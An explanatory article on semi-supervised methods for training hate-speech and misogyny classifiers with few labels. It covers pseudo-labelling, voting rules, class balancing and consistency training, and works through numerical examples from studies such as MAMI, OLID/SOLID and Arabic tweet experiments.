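# Semi-supervised learning for harmful-content classification when labels are scarce

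## Why are labels scarce for harmful content, and what could unlabelled posts add?

Online platforms and researchers use automatic classifiers to find hateful, misogynistic or otherwise toxic posts. A classifier takes in a post, or a meme (a picture with a caption laid over it), and returns a score, the estimated probability that the content is harmful. The operator picks a cut-off, and posts that score above it go to a moderator or are removed.

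Developers usually build a harmful-content classifier from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has been trained on large amounts of ordinary text to represent each word in the context of its sentence. They then fine-tune the model by attaching a small output layer, feeding in posts that people have labelled, and adjusting the model's weights until its probabilities match the labels. Pretraining doesn't teach the model where a platform draws the line between an insult and hate speech, so it has to learn this from the labels.

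Four labelled collections recur in the research:

- MAMI holds 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes, half of them misogynous. Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, released it for a public competition, with extra labels for four types of misogyny: shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence.
- Hateful Memes holds exactly 10,000 memes. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built it so that a model usually needs both the picture and the caption to get the answer.
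- OLID holds 14,100 English tweets with labels for whether they are offensive and, if so, at whom they aim. Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *SOLID*, describe it and use it as the starting point for a much larger collection.
- Civil Comments holds roughly two million reader comments from news sites, which crowd workers rated for toxicity.

### Where the cost of labels comes from

Harmful posts are rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, some sampled at random and some weighted by engagement. In the random sample, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day, found 0.7 per cent under a definition that also counted attacks on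 political groups. Merely offensive tweets are more common, but Rosenthal and colleagues still put them below 3 per cent of a random sample.

If 0.29 per cent of tweets are hateful, a team choosing tweets at random must label about 345,000 to find 1,000 hateful ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or about eight cents a comment. At that rate, finding the 1,000 hateful tweets would cost nearly $29,000, most of it spent on labelling harmless tweets.

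Dataset builders avoid this expense by searching for posts that are likely to be harmful. OLID, for example, consists of tweets found by keyword search, and about a third of them are offensive. But Rosenthal and colleagues note that the keywords brought in explicit offence, which is easier to classify than implicit offence.

Annotators also disagree, so one opinion per post is rarely enough. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

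kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) report a kappa of 0.79 for *MISO-BR*, a collection of Brazilian posts labelled for misogyny, based on observed agreement of 0.895 and chance agreement of 0.503. That is high for this field, and the team had deliberately enriched the sample with misogynous posts. Even so, the three annotators disagreed on 15.8 per cent of items. One was "Que mulher besta!!", roughly "what a silly woman", and readers can reasonably disagree about whether gender is the point of the insult. Kappa was 0.50 in the 540,000-tweet audit and 0.58 for misogyny in MAMI, falling to 0.34 when MAMI's annotators named the type of misogyny.

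Some disagreement between annotators comes from subjective judgement rather than carelessness. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, annotators gave identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they had corrected slips and accepted answers compatible with their own, agreement reached at least 72 per cent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, meaning that annotators kept their own reading but accepted the other as valid. Labels also depend on the annotators' expertise. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites work in which amateurs labelled more text as hate than experts did, even when both groups had training.

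Better instructions help annotators agree, but writing and testing them takes work. When Hakimi and colleagues first asked annotators for a single overall judgement of hostility to immigrants, agreement (kappa) was only 0.175. They then asked two questions instead, whether the comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively, and agreement on a comparable scale rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. Researchers commonly resolve the remaining disagreement by collecting several judgements and taking the majority, which multiplies the work, as with the 540,000 tweets that needed 1.6 million labels.

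Memes are slower than text. Annotators for *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (2021) spent about 8.5 minutes each on a meme. Three annotators working at that pace would need about 3,400 hours for 8,000 memes. (The 27 minutes per meme that Kiela and colleagues report is not comparable, since it includes rebuilding each meme on a licensed stock photograph.)

Labelling can also harm annotators psychologically, which Hakimi and colleagues list among the reasons for using a machine instead. Annotators for the tweet audit were screened, warned about the content and allowed to withdraw. It is hard to say how much this adds to the price of a label.

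Labels also go out of date, or don't carry over to other platforms and countries. Deligianni, Horne and Doumas (2026), in *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language*, point to "backlash" rhetoric, the claim that feminism now oppresses men, as a more recent form of misogyny that existing guidelines mostly omit. A classifier trained under those guidelines is not trained to flag it. Mangurkar and Stuart (2026), in *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny*, find that misogynous vocabulary varies so much between platforms that models trained on one do poorly on another. The targets of hate also vary by language and country. In the HateDay sample, political groups were the target of up to 66 per cent of hate in German tweets, while religious hate made up 41 per cent in India and did not appear in Kenya.

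Unlabelled posts have none of these costs, and they are plentiful. The audit drew on all 375 million tweets from a single day. Hakimi and colleagues had 277,902 usable comments and bought human labels for fewer than 2 per cent of them. They also cite a survey in which 94 per cent of practitioners called annotation a limiting factor. The same study shows that a large language model can now label a comment for about a tenth of a cent, but these labels are guesses and can be wrong.

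### What a classifier could learn from posts without labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled set from the same task. Chapelle et al. (2006), in a standard textbook, place it halfway between supervised learning, where every example has a label, and unsupervised learning, where none does.

Suppose the labelled set includes a post marked misogynous that contains the phrase "back to the kitchen", but no posts that mention sandwiches. The unlabelled pool, meaning the training posts that nobody has labelled, holds hundreds of posts that contain both "back to the kitchen" and "make me a sandwich". A method that uses both sets can connect the two phrases, and the classifier may then flag a post that contains only the second. Some methods have a model assign labels to the pool, called pseudo-labels, while others use the pool without labelling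 it.

A classifier estimates P(Y | X), the probability of label Y given post X. Labelled examples are draws from the joint distribution P(X, Y), but unlabelled posts are draws from P(X) alone, so they show only which kinds of post exist and how common each is. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explains that unlabelled posts can help only if P(X) carries some information about P(Y | X). Every semi-supervised method assumes some such link, usually in one of the forms below.

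The smoothness assumption is that similar posts share a label. "Women are gold-diggers" and "women use men for money" make the same accusation, and Deligianni and colleagues class both as hostile sexism, so a label on the first should also apply to the second. But similar posts can also have different labels. Kiela and colleagues give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a picture of a skunk and a compliment over a picture of roses. They added such pairs to Hateful Memes on purpose, but ordinary data contains them too. Of the 109 harmless MAMI memes that at least three quarters of the competing teams wrongly flagged, 38 per cent contained stock words and phrases such as "make me a sandwich".

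The cluster assumption adds that each class forms groups with few posts between them. The boundary between harmful and harmless posts should run through these sparse regions. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains that a boundary through a dense region would probably split a group. Unlabelled posts help locate the sparse regions. For example, OLID contains the insult "Anyone care what that dirtbag says?" and the compliment "you are also the king of taste", and plausibly few posts lie between insults and compliments like these.

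For hate speech proper, the gap is much less obvious. Under HateDay's rules, "Venezuelans are useless" is hateful, while "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is only offensive because it attacks no group. Classifiers often confuse the two. In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the tweets with the top 0.5 per cent of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. If the boundary between the two classes runs through a dense cluster of angry posts, the distribution of those posts gives little help in locating it.

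Finally, the labelled and unlabelled posts should come from the same distribution. *Bayesian Semi-supervised Inference via a Debiased Modeling Approach* (2025) states this condition and relates it to labels that are "missing completely at random", meaning that chance alone decides which posts are labelled. A team breaks the condition if it labels German tweets such as "Greens are vermin" and draws its unlabelled posts from India, where hateful posts more often attack Muslims. It also breaks the condition, less visibly, if it labels a keyword sample like OLID, where a third of posts are offensive, and adds unlabelled posts from a random stream, where under 3 per cent are. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) warns that when assumptions of this kind fail, adding unlabelled data can make a classifier worse.

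### How experiments imitate scarcity

Most researchers test these methods on a labelled dataset, keeping the labels on a random part of it and hiding the rest, rather than on data that was never labelled. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this with MAMI in *SemiMemes*. They set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 training memes for validation, split the others into a labelled and an unlabelled part, and ran the experiment with 5, 10 and 30 per cent labelled.

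The design gives two reference points. The supervised-only baseline is the model trained on the labelled posts alone, and the fully supervised ceiling is the same model trained with every label restored. The gap in performance between them is roughly the improvement available, and a semi-supervised method is useful if it closes part of that gap.

The label ratio is the share of the training set whose labels the method may use, so the label count, or number of labelled posts, also depends on the size of the dataset. Five per cent of 8,000 posts is 400, five per cent of 80,000 is 4,000, and five per cent of a collection as large as Civil Comments is about 100,000. A model with 400 labelled examples is in a very different position from one with 100,000, so a table that groups results from different datasets by label ratio should also give the label counts.

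Hiding labels at random also makes the experiment easier than the real task, because the labelled and unlabelled parts come from the same distribution. In MAMI, half the memes in the pool are misogynous, whereas only a fraction of a per cent of a day's tweets are hateful. The validation set has 2,000 labelled memes, five times the 400 that a 5 per cent share of the remaining 8,000 would provide for training. A team that could afford only 400 labels would not have a validation set that large.

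### How to read the scores

Passos and colleagues fine-tuned BERTimbau, a Brazilian Portuguese version of BERT, on 716 posts and tested it on 180 others. The counts form a confusion matrix:

| | Classifier: misogynous | Classifier: not misogynous |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators: misogynous** | 74 | 16 |
| **Annotators: not misogynous** | 14 | 76 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that were misogynous, 74 out of 88, or 0.84. Recall is the share of misogynous posts that the classifier flagged, 74 out of 90, or 0.82. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.83 here. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low.

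The same calculation for the harmless class gives an F1 of 0.84. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the class F1 scores, is 0.83. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, so it is also 0.83 here because the classes are equal in size. With only 180 test posts, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from 0.77 to 0.88, so a gain of two or three points could easily be luck.

Macro-F1 and weighted F1 diverge when harmful posts are rare. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, were run on 1,000 posts of which 50 were misogynous, it would catch about 41 of them and wrongly flag about 148 harmless posts. Precision would fall to 0.22 and macro-F1 to 0.63, but weighted F1 would rise to 0.88 because the large harmless class dominates it. Passos and colleagues calculate that precision is 0.05 at a prevalence of 1 per cent, so nineteen flags in twenty are false. Lower prevalence probably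 explains part of the gap in HateDay, where Tonneau and colleagues report an average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) of 40 per cent on academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on a representative day of tweets.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The Brazilian classifier has an AUROC of 0.90, and would still have one of about 0.90 on the stream where most of its flags are wrong.

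Studies differ in which of these measures they report. Those on Hateful Memes usually report AUROC. The MAMI competition used macro-F1 for whether a meme is misogynous and weighted F1 for the four types of misogyny, with each type weighted by its number of true cases. So three-point gains on different measures are not equivalent.

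## How does pseudo-labelling turn unlabelled posts into training data?

A team with only 400 labelled posts can train a classifier on them and use it to score every post in the unlabelled pool. Pseudo-labelling selects the posts whose predictions look reliable and adds them to the training set, treating the predicted labels as if annotators had supplied them. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such methods, lists this among the oldest approaches to semi-supervised learning. The method works with any classifier that outputs a confidence with its prediction.

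### The self-training loop

Self-training usually repeats the procedure over several rounds:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on the human-labelled posts.
2. Run the teacher on every post in the pool and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Accept the predictions that pass some test of reliability, such as a high probability, and move those posts out of the pool with their pseudo-labels.
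4. Train a new model, the student, on the human-labelled and pseudo-labelled posts together.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2. Stop when the pool is empty or no remaining prediction passes the test.

Pseudo-labelling can teach a classifier that recognises "back to the kitchen" to recognise "make me a sandwich" as well. The first teacher gives high scores to pool posts that contain both phrases, and the student trained on them learns to associate "make me a sandwich" with misogyny. In the next round, posts that contain only "make me a sandwich" may also score highly. Mistakes spread the same way. If the first teacher flags a few harmless posts about sandwich shops, the student trains on them as misogyny and will probably flag more.

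Step 3 matters because, as Amini and colleagues point out, the student ends up performing just like the teacher if the team pseudo-labels the whole pool in the first round. Those labels are all the teacher's own predictions, so training on them only teaches the student to reproduce them.

### What the student minimises

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one post is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. For a post labelled "hateful", the loss is 0.22 if the model gives that class a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gives 0.2.

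Self-training adds up two averages:

L = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ × (1/m) × Σ ℓ(uⱼ, ŷⱼ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one post, x and y are the n human-labelled posts and their labels, and u and ŷ are the m accepted posts and their pseudo-labels. Amini and colleagues' version also penalizes large weights. Since each sum is an average, γ alone sets how much the pseudo-labels count as a group. At γ = 1 they count as much as the human labels, whether there are 600 pseudo-labels or 60,000.

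Many teams skip the weighting and shuffle the human-labelled and pseudo-labelled posts together. Every post then counts equally, so with 400 human labels and 6,000 pseudo-labels, the pseudo-labels carry about 94% of the weight in the loss.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) popularised the technique for neural networks. Its method recalculates the pseudo-labels at every update to the network in a single training run, instead of working in rounds. The weight on the pseudo-labels stays at zero for the first 100 passes through the data, then rises steadily to 3 by the 600th, so that the model learns from the real labels first. On images of handwritten digits, the method cut the error rate from 21.9 to 16.2 per cent with 100 labels, and from 3.7 to 2.8 per cent with 3,000.

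Lee used hard pseudo-labels, which record only the most probable class. A soft pseudo-label keeps the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a post a 0.8 probability of being hateful. With the hard label "hateful", the student's loss keeps falling as its own probability p approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is −0.8 × ln(p) − 0.2 × ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8, so the student learns to match the teacher's uncertainty as well as its predicted class.

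Hard pseudo-labels discard the teacher's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lee shows that training on them has the same effect as penalising uncertain predictions on unlabelled data, which pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. The boundary belongs there if the cluster assumption holds. Where the assumption may not hold, such as between hateful and merely offensive posts, hard labels can make the student confident about borderline cases.

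### Which predictions to accept

The simplest rule is to accept a prediction if its probability is above a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.95. When hateful posts are rare, this can work much worse than the overall accuracy suggests. In the following invented example, 500 of the 10,000 posts in the pool are hateful.

| | Accepted as hateful | Accepted as clean | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
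| **Truly hateful (500)** | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| **Truly clean (9,500)** | 95 | 6,000 | 3,405 |

The team accepts 6,295 pseudo-labels, and 97.7 per cent of them are correct. But only 150 of the 245 "hateful" labels, or 61 per cent, are correct. The other 95 are on clean posts. The teacher wrongly flags only 1 per cent of clean posts, but there are 19 clean posts for every hateful one. If only 0.29 per cent of the pool were hateful, the rate that Tonneau and colleagues found in random tweets, the same teacher would correctly flag about 9 posts and wrongly flag 100.

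The 95 wrong labels also probably follow a pattern. They fall on clean posts that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it, and training on them reinforces the classifier's tendency to confuse the two. 300 of the 500 hateful posts never enter the training set, and these are probably the less obvious ones.

Jin and Wilhelm (2022), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move*, ran into this problem with real memes. They trained a model on 8,928 labelled memes, mostly from Hateful Memes, and applied it to 6,623 from another collection. They accepted a meme as hateful only if the model's predicted probability of hatefulness was at least 0.995, and as harmless only if it was at most 0.005. After reviewing the 822 memes accepted as hateful, they judged that only 282 (34 per cent) might actually be hateful. The others included a cheerful joke about Minecraft outliving Fortnite,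 which they suspect the model flagged because of the word "died".

Adding the pseudo-labelled memes lowered AUROC on the test set from 76.9 to 75.9 under one training configuration and from 78.5 to 77.8 under another. Adding only the 282 hand-checked memes also lowered it, to 76.6 and 74.3, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Jin and Wilhelm noticed that the meaning of the added memes was mostly clear from the picture or the caption alone, while most of the test memes required both.

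A threshold of 0.95 keeps errors below one in twenty only if the teacher is calibrated, meaning that 95 per cent of the posts it scores at 0.95 really are hateful. A teacher can be well calibrated on its labelled data and badly calibrated on the unlabelled pool. Suppose half the labelled posts are hateful, as in MAMI, but only 5 per cent of the pool. On the labelled data, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a post is hateful. The ratio of hateful to clean posts is 19 times lower in the pool, so the same score there means odds of 1 to 1. A post accepted at that score is then as likely to be clean as hateful, even if hateful posts look exactly the same in both places.

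By the same calculation, a score of 0.999 still corresponds to a probability of about 98 per cent, which may be why several of the studies below set their thresholds so high. But Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies heavily on the model's confidence, which may be distorted because the model learned from so few labels. A team can also set separate thresholds for the two classes.

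#### Taking the top share of each class

The team can instead rank the posts within each predicted class by probability and accept, for instance, the top 10 per cent of each. Both classes then gain examples in every round, even if no hateful prediction reaches 0.95. Amini and colleagues describe a related method that ranks the whole pool, accepts a small share at first, and raises the share each round until it reaches half.

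These rules accept a fixed number of posts however poor the predictions are, whereas a threshold at least lets the team accept none.

#### Balancing the classes

Class balancing means accepting a larger fraction of the predictions for rare classes. *CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version for image recognition. In one dataset, the largest of ten classes had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. A standard semi-supervised model recognised only 8.4 per cent of the test images in the smallest class, but it was right 97.7 per cent of the time when it predicted that class. Because predictions of rare classes appeared to be few but usually correct, Wei and colleagues kept more of them.

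With two classes, their rule accepts every post predicted as hateful, and a fraction of those predicted as clean:

fraction = (hateful labelled posts / clean labelled posts)^α

The exponent α controls the strength of the balancing, and the rule takes the most confident "clean" predictions first. In the invented example, suppose the labelled set has the same 1 to 19 ratio as the pool and α is 1. The team would keep all 245 "hateful" posts and about 318 of the 6,050 "clean" ones. The training set would be far better balanced, but roughly 17 per cent of the pseudo-labels would be wrong, up from 2.3 per cent. The error rate rises because the team keeps all 95 clean posts that the teacher mislabelled as hateful but drops most of the "clean" labels, nearly all of which were correct.

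Precision on the rare class looked high in the image experiments partly because Wei and colleagues measured it on a test set with equal numbers of every class. If the invented teacher ran on 500 hateful and 500 clean posts, it would flag 150 of the hateful posts and 5 of the clean ones, and its precision would be 97 per cent. Before a team uses class balancing on hate speech, it should therefore check precision on a sample with a realistic share of hateful posts.

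#### Letting several models vote

Two classifiers can also label posts for each other. In this method, called co-training, each classifier uses a different part of every example. Co-training assumes that either part would be enough to classify the example, given plenty of labels. A meme can be split into picture and caption, but Kiela and colleagues built the Hateful Memes dataset so that one alone usually isn't enough.

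*Democratic co-learning* (Zhou and Goldman, 2004) removed the need for separate parts. It gives the same data to several different learning algorithms, which tend to make different mistakes, and uses their majority vote. The benefit is large in the best case, where the models make their mistakes independently. If two such teachers each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean posts and caught 30 per cent of hateful ones, both would flag only about 1 of the 9,500 clean posts, but also only 45 of the 500 hateful ones. Real models trained on the same labels share many of their errors, so the true benefit is smaller.

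The models' votes can be combined in more than one way. Suppose three models estimate the probability that a post is hateful as 0.999, 0.995 and 0.60. Majority voting with a threshold of 0.99 adds the post to the training data as hateful, because two of the three estimates exceed the threshold. Average voting with the same threshold leaves it out, because the mean is 0.86.

More recent selection rules also use a model's past predictions. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) applies one such rule to harmful requests sent to chatbots. After each pass through the data, the rule measures how far the score for a class exceeds the next-highest score and updates a running average of that margin. It rejects a confident current prediction if the model predicted a different class a few passes earlier.

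### One round and fifteen rounds on Arabic tweets

Alsafari and Sadaoui (2021), in *Ensemble-based Semi-Supervised Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, compared several of these rules on Arabic tweets. They had 5,340 labelled tweets, about a third of them hateful, and used 3,738 for training and 1,602 for testing. Their unlabelled pool contained one million tweets.

Alsafari and Sadaoui trained three classifiers. One was a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of model, which used short sequences of words and characters. The other two were neural networks that start from a vector for each word. The convolutional network (CNN) picks out short phrases, and the BiLSTM reads the tweet word by word in both directions. All three labelled the pool, and each was then retrained once on the human labels plus the new labels that a rule had accepted. The last three columns give macro-F1.

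| Selection rule and threshold | Pseudo-labels accepted | SVM | CNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised-only baseline) | 0 | 86.46 | 88.24 | 87.25 |
| Class balancing, 0.999 | 1,134 | 86.10 | 88.32 | 87.87 |
| Average voting, 0.999 | 6,064 | 86.24 | 89.41 | 88.76 |
| Majority voting, 0.999 | 15,405 | 86.14 | 89.48 | 89.30 |
| Average voting, 0.99 | 27,233 | 85.55 | 89.95 | 89.98 |
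| Majority voting, 0.99 | 62,534 | 86.44 | 90.20 | 89.34 |

Both networks gained two to three points at best. For the CNN, that meant classifying 21 more hateful tweets and 6 more clean ones correctly, out of 1,602. The best score slightly overstates the method's benefit because it is the highest of five on the same test set. But every rule improved both networks, which would be surprising if the pseudo-labels had no effect.

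Lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the score in five of the six comparisons. The benefit of the extra posts apparently outweighed the harm from their errors, even though human labels made up only about 6 per cent of the largest training set. Class balancing helped the networks little, perhaps because it added only 1,134 posts. That is exactly the number of hateful tweets needed to balance a training set of 2,436 clean and 1,302 hateful ones.

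The SVM did not improve under any rule. This may be because an SVM's boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it, while examples with confident pseudo-labels tend to lie far from it. Alsafari and Sadaoui suggest instead that such models may need fewer examples.

The same two researchers ran the full loop in a separate experiment, with 9,338 labelled tweets, a pool of five million and a threshold of 0.999. They used only the CNN to label the pool. Over fifteen rounds they accepted 43,439 pseudo-labels, and macro-F1 rose from 88.59 to a peak of 89.60. When they chose pseudo-labels by averaging two networks, the CNN gained almost as much after a single round, so most of the fifteen rounds were probably unnecessary.

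The results were very different when they started with fewer labels and ran up to five rounds:

| Labelled tweets at the start | Share of the full labelled set | Gain in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 934 | 10 per cent | 7.9 |
| 2,334 | 25 per cent | 4.2 |
| 4,669 | 50 per cent | 0.7 |

The classifier scored only about 77 when trained on 934 human labels, so even after the gain from pseudo-labelling it was several points below the score from training on all 9,338 human labels alone.

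Accuracy figures don't measure redundancy among the pseudo-labelled tweets, which was also a problem in this experiment. An obscene hashtag was trending while the researchers collected the pool, and after a few rounds most of the confident "offensive" predictions were for tweets containing it. Those labels were correct, but the classifier learned almost nothing from the hundredth tweet with the same hashtag. In a version of the experiment that balanced the classes, leaving the hashtag out improved the score.

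High thresholds favour this kind of easy, repetitive post. After all the rounds, the classifier still missed a tweet telling a woman that the kitchen awaited her, because it contained no slur. It also still flagged posts that repeated an insult about an ethnic or national group in order to reject it.

### SOLID: four models label nine million tweets

Rosenthal and colleagues used voting to extend OLID, whose labels have three levels. Level A separates offensive tweets from the rest. Level B separates offensive tweets that have a target from those that are just swearing, and level C records whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. Each level covers only some of the tweets in the one above, so labels quickly become scarce. OLID has only 551 untargeted tweets at level B and 430 in the "something else" class at level C.

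SOLID adapted Zhou and Goldman's approach under the name democratic co-training. It trained four models on OLID: BERT, an LSTM (a network that reads word by word), FastText (a small, fast network that uses fragments of words), and a simple score based on how often words and word pairs occur in each class. It collected tweets by searching for very common words such as "the" and "of", which avoids OLID's bias towards offensive keywords, and ran all four models on over nine million of them in a single round.

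SOLID records the average of the four models' confidences rather than a vote, along with their standard deviation, which measures how much the models disagree. For the tweet "His kissing days are over, he's a pelican now!", the four probabilities of being offensive were 0.66, 0.30, 0.57 and 0.52, giving an average of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.13. *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a competition entry that used the data, observes that the scores come with no set boundary between categories, so each user has to choose a cut-off. Rosenthal and colleagues kept a tweet for level A only if its average was below 0.20 or above 0.70, which excludes this tweet.

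They also checked some of the predictions by hand. Of 2,380 tweets that all four models had classed as offensive, with BERT and the LSTM at a confidence of 0.8 or higher, 193 (8 per cent) were not offensive. Where all four agreed but with less confidence, the error rate was 20 per cent (165 of 835). Both error rates are far lower than the 66 per cent that Jin and Wilhelm found among their "hateful" memes, even though offensive tweets are rare too. This is probably because the confident cases were easy. A list of 22 swear words could classify the easy tweets with an F1 of 0.936.

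To measure the benefit, Rosenthal and colleagues trained BERT and FastText on OLID alone and then on OLID plus SOLID. They tested both on OLID's own test set and on a larger one drawn from the new tweets. The table shows macro-F1 before and after adding SOLID.

| | BERT, OLID test | BERT, SOLID test | FastText, OLID test | FastText, SOLID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: offensive?** | 0.816 → 0.809 | 0.922 → 0.923 | 0.662 → 0.720 | 0.856 → 0.860 |
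| **B: targeted?** | 0.687 → 0.729 | 0.559 → 0.666 | 0.470 → 0.591 | 0.355 → 0.493 |
| **C: which target?** | 0.589 → 0.643 | 0.627 → 0.645 | 0.590 → 0.515 | 0.387 → 0.504 |

BERT gained nothing at level A, where human labels were most plentiful, but gained between 2 and 11 points at levels B and C. FastText improved in five of the six comparisons. Its largest gain was at level B, where its score with OLID alone was no better than that of always answering "targeted".

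FastText's level C results show opposite effects on the two test sets, and SOLID's is more reliable because it is larger. OLID's test set has only 213 tweets at level C and 27 untargeted tweets at level B, so a few tweets can change the score by several points. SOLID's test set is also flawed, at level A, because 2,500 of its 5,993 tweets were labelled "not offensive" directly from the models' confident predictions, which helps to explain scores above 0.9.

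Rosenthal and colleagues trained these BERT models on very little of SOLID. For levels A and B, they used a sample of 20,000 tweets and found that adding more did not help. At level A, BERT did better when it was trained on the machine-labelled tweets before the human-labelled ones. The reverse order worked better at levels B and C, where Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that ending on so few human-labelled tweets made the model overfit, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of those tweets.

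SOLID's averages can also serve directly as soft pseudo-labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), who won levels B and C of a competition based on the dataset, compared hard and soft labels in *Galileo at SemEval-2020 Task 12* using two pretrained language models, ALBERT and ERNIE 2.0. At level B, soft labels raised macro-F1 from 0.681 to 0.704 for ALBERT and from 0.688 to 0.712 for ERNIE. At level C, both models gained a little over one point. Each figure is an average of five runs.

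## Does training on altered copies of a post help?

Self-training learns mostly from posts that are easy for the teacher model to classify, because those are the ones that pass the confidence threshold. Consistency training makes more use of each unlabelled post by automatically altering a copy and training the model to give the same answer for both versions. Suppose a classifier gives "a woman's place is in the kitchen" a 0.97 probability of being misogynous, but gives the paraphrase "women should stay by the stove" only 0.60. The two posts mean the same thing, so at least one score is inaccurate, and training can narrow the gap without a label for either post.

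Researchers call automatically altering posts "augmentation". For text, this usually means replacing words with synonyms, swapping or deleting words, or translating a post into another language and back (back-translation).

### How a label spreads through altered copies

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, applied the idea to text with a method called UDA. Each training step sums two losses. One is the usual cross-entropy on labelled posts. The other measures the difference between the model's probabilities for an unlabelled post and for its altered copy. UDA holds the original's probabilities fixed during the step, so training moves the copy's probabilities towards them.

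Xie and colleagues explain why this needs few labels by imagining a line between any two posts that augmentation can turn into one another. Posts connected by these lines, directly or through other posts, form a group. If augmentation never changes a label, all the posts in a group have the same label, so one labelled post is enough to label the whole group. Altering only the labelled posts would spread their labels no further than their immediate neighbours, but altering unlabelled posts as well spreads the labels from neighbour to neighbour through the group.

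On this picture, the method fails on a new post only if no labelled post belongs to the same group. With m labelled posts drawn at random, the probability of that is

Σ Pᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)^m

where Pᵢ is the share of posts in group i. With 20 labels and 10 groups of equal size, it is 12 per cent. With 100 equal groups, it is 82 per cent. More varied alterations link more posts and leave fewer groups, which is why Xie and colleagues prefer back-translation to small random changes.

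With 20 labelled film reviews from IMDb, UDA reached an error rate of 4.2 per cent, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had 25,000 labels. But film reviews are usually long and repeat the same judgement several times, so one bad translation rarely changes the overall judgement, whereas a tweet's label can depend on a single word. If augmentation turns even one hateful post into a harmless one, it links the hateful and harmless groups, and labels can spread from one to the other.

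### FixMatch, followed through for one post

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined consistency training with pseudo-labels and a confidence threshold. It makes two copies of every unlabelled example, a weak one with slight changes and a strong one with large changes. The model labels the weak copy, then trains on the strong copy using that label. For photographs, a weak alteration flips or shifts the picture, and a strong one may distort the colours and blank out a patch. For text, a weak alteration might add slight noise to the numbers that represent each word, and a strong one might be a back-translation.

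Here is an invented example with the pool post "make me a sandwich and stop talking":

1. The model gives the weak copy a 0.97 probability of being misogynous.
2. The threshold is 0.95, so FixMatch accepts the hard pseudo-label "misogynous".
3. Back-translation produces the strong copy "fix me a sandwich and be quiet", to which the model gives only 0.70.
4. The loss is −ln(0.70), or 0.36, and the update to the weights raises the model's probability for the strong copy.

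Training on the original post with the same pseudo-label would have produced a loss of about −ln(0.97), or 0.03, so the model would have learned almost nothing. The strong copy is a harder version of a post the model already classifies with confidence.

If the weak copy had scored 0.90, FixMatch would have set the post's loss to zero, which is called masking. The post would have stayed in the pool, and the model would have labeled it again the next time it came up, as in Lee's method.

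The full loss for one training step is

L = (1/B) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ × (1/μB) × Σ 1[max(qⱼ) ≥ τ] × ℓ(S(uⱼ), ŷⱼ)

The first term is the cross-entropy ℓ averaged over B weakly altered labelled posts. In the second term, qⱼ holds the model's probabilities for the weak copy of unlabelled post uⱼ, ŷⱼ is the most probable class, and S(uⱼ) is the strong copy. The bracket equals 1 if the highest probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95, λ to 1, B to 64 and μ to 7, so each step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled examples.

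The second sum is divided by all 448 unlabelled posts, including the masked ones. If 112 of them pass the threshold with an average loss of 0.36, the term is 0.36 × 112/448, or 0.09. Few posts pass early in training, so the pseudo-labels have little effect at first, and their effect grows as the model becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is why FixMatch doesn't need a schedule like Lee's, which raises the weight on pseudo-labels over time.

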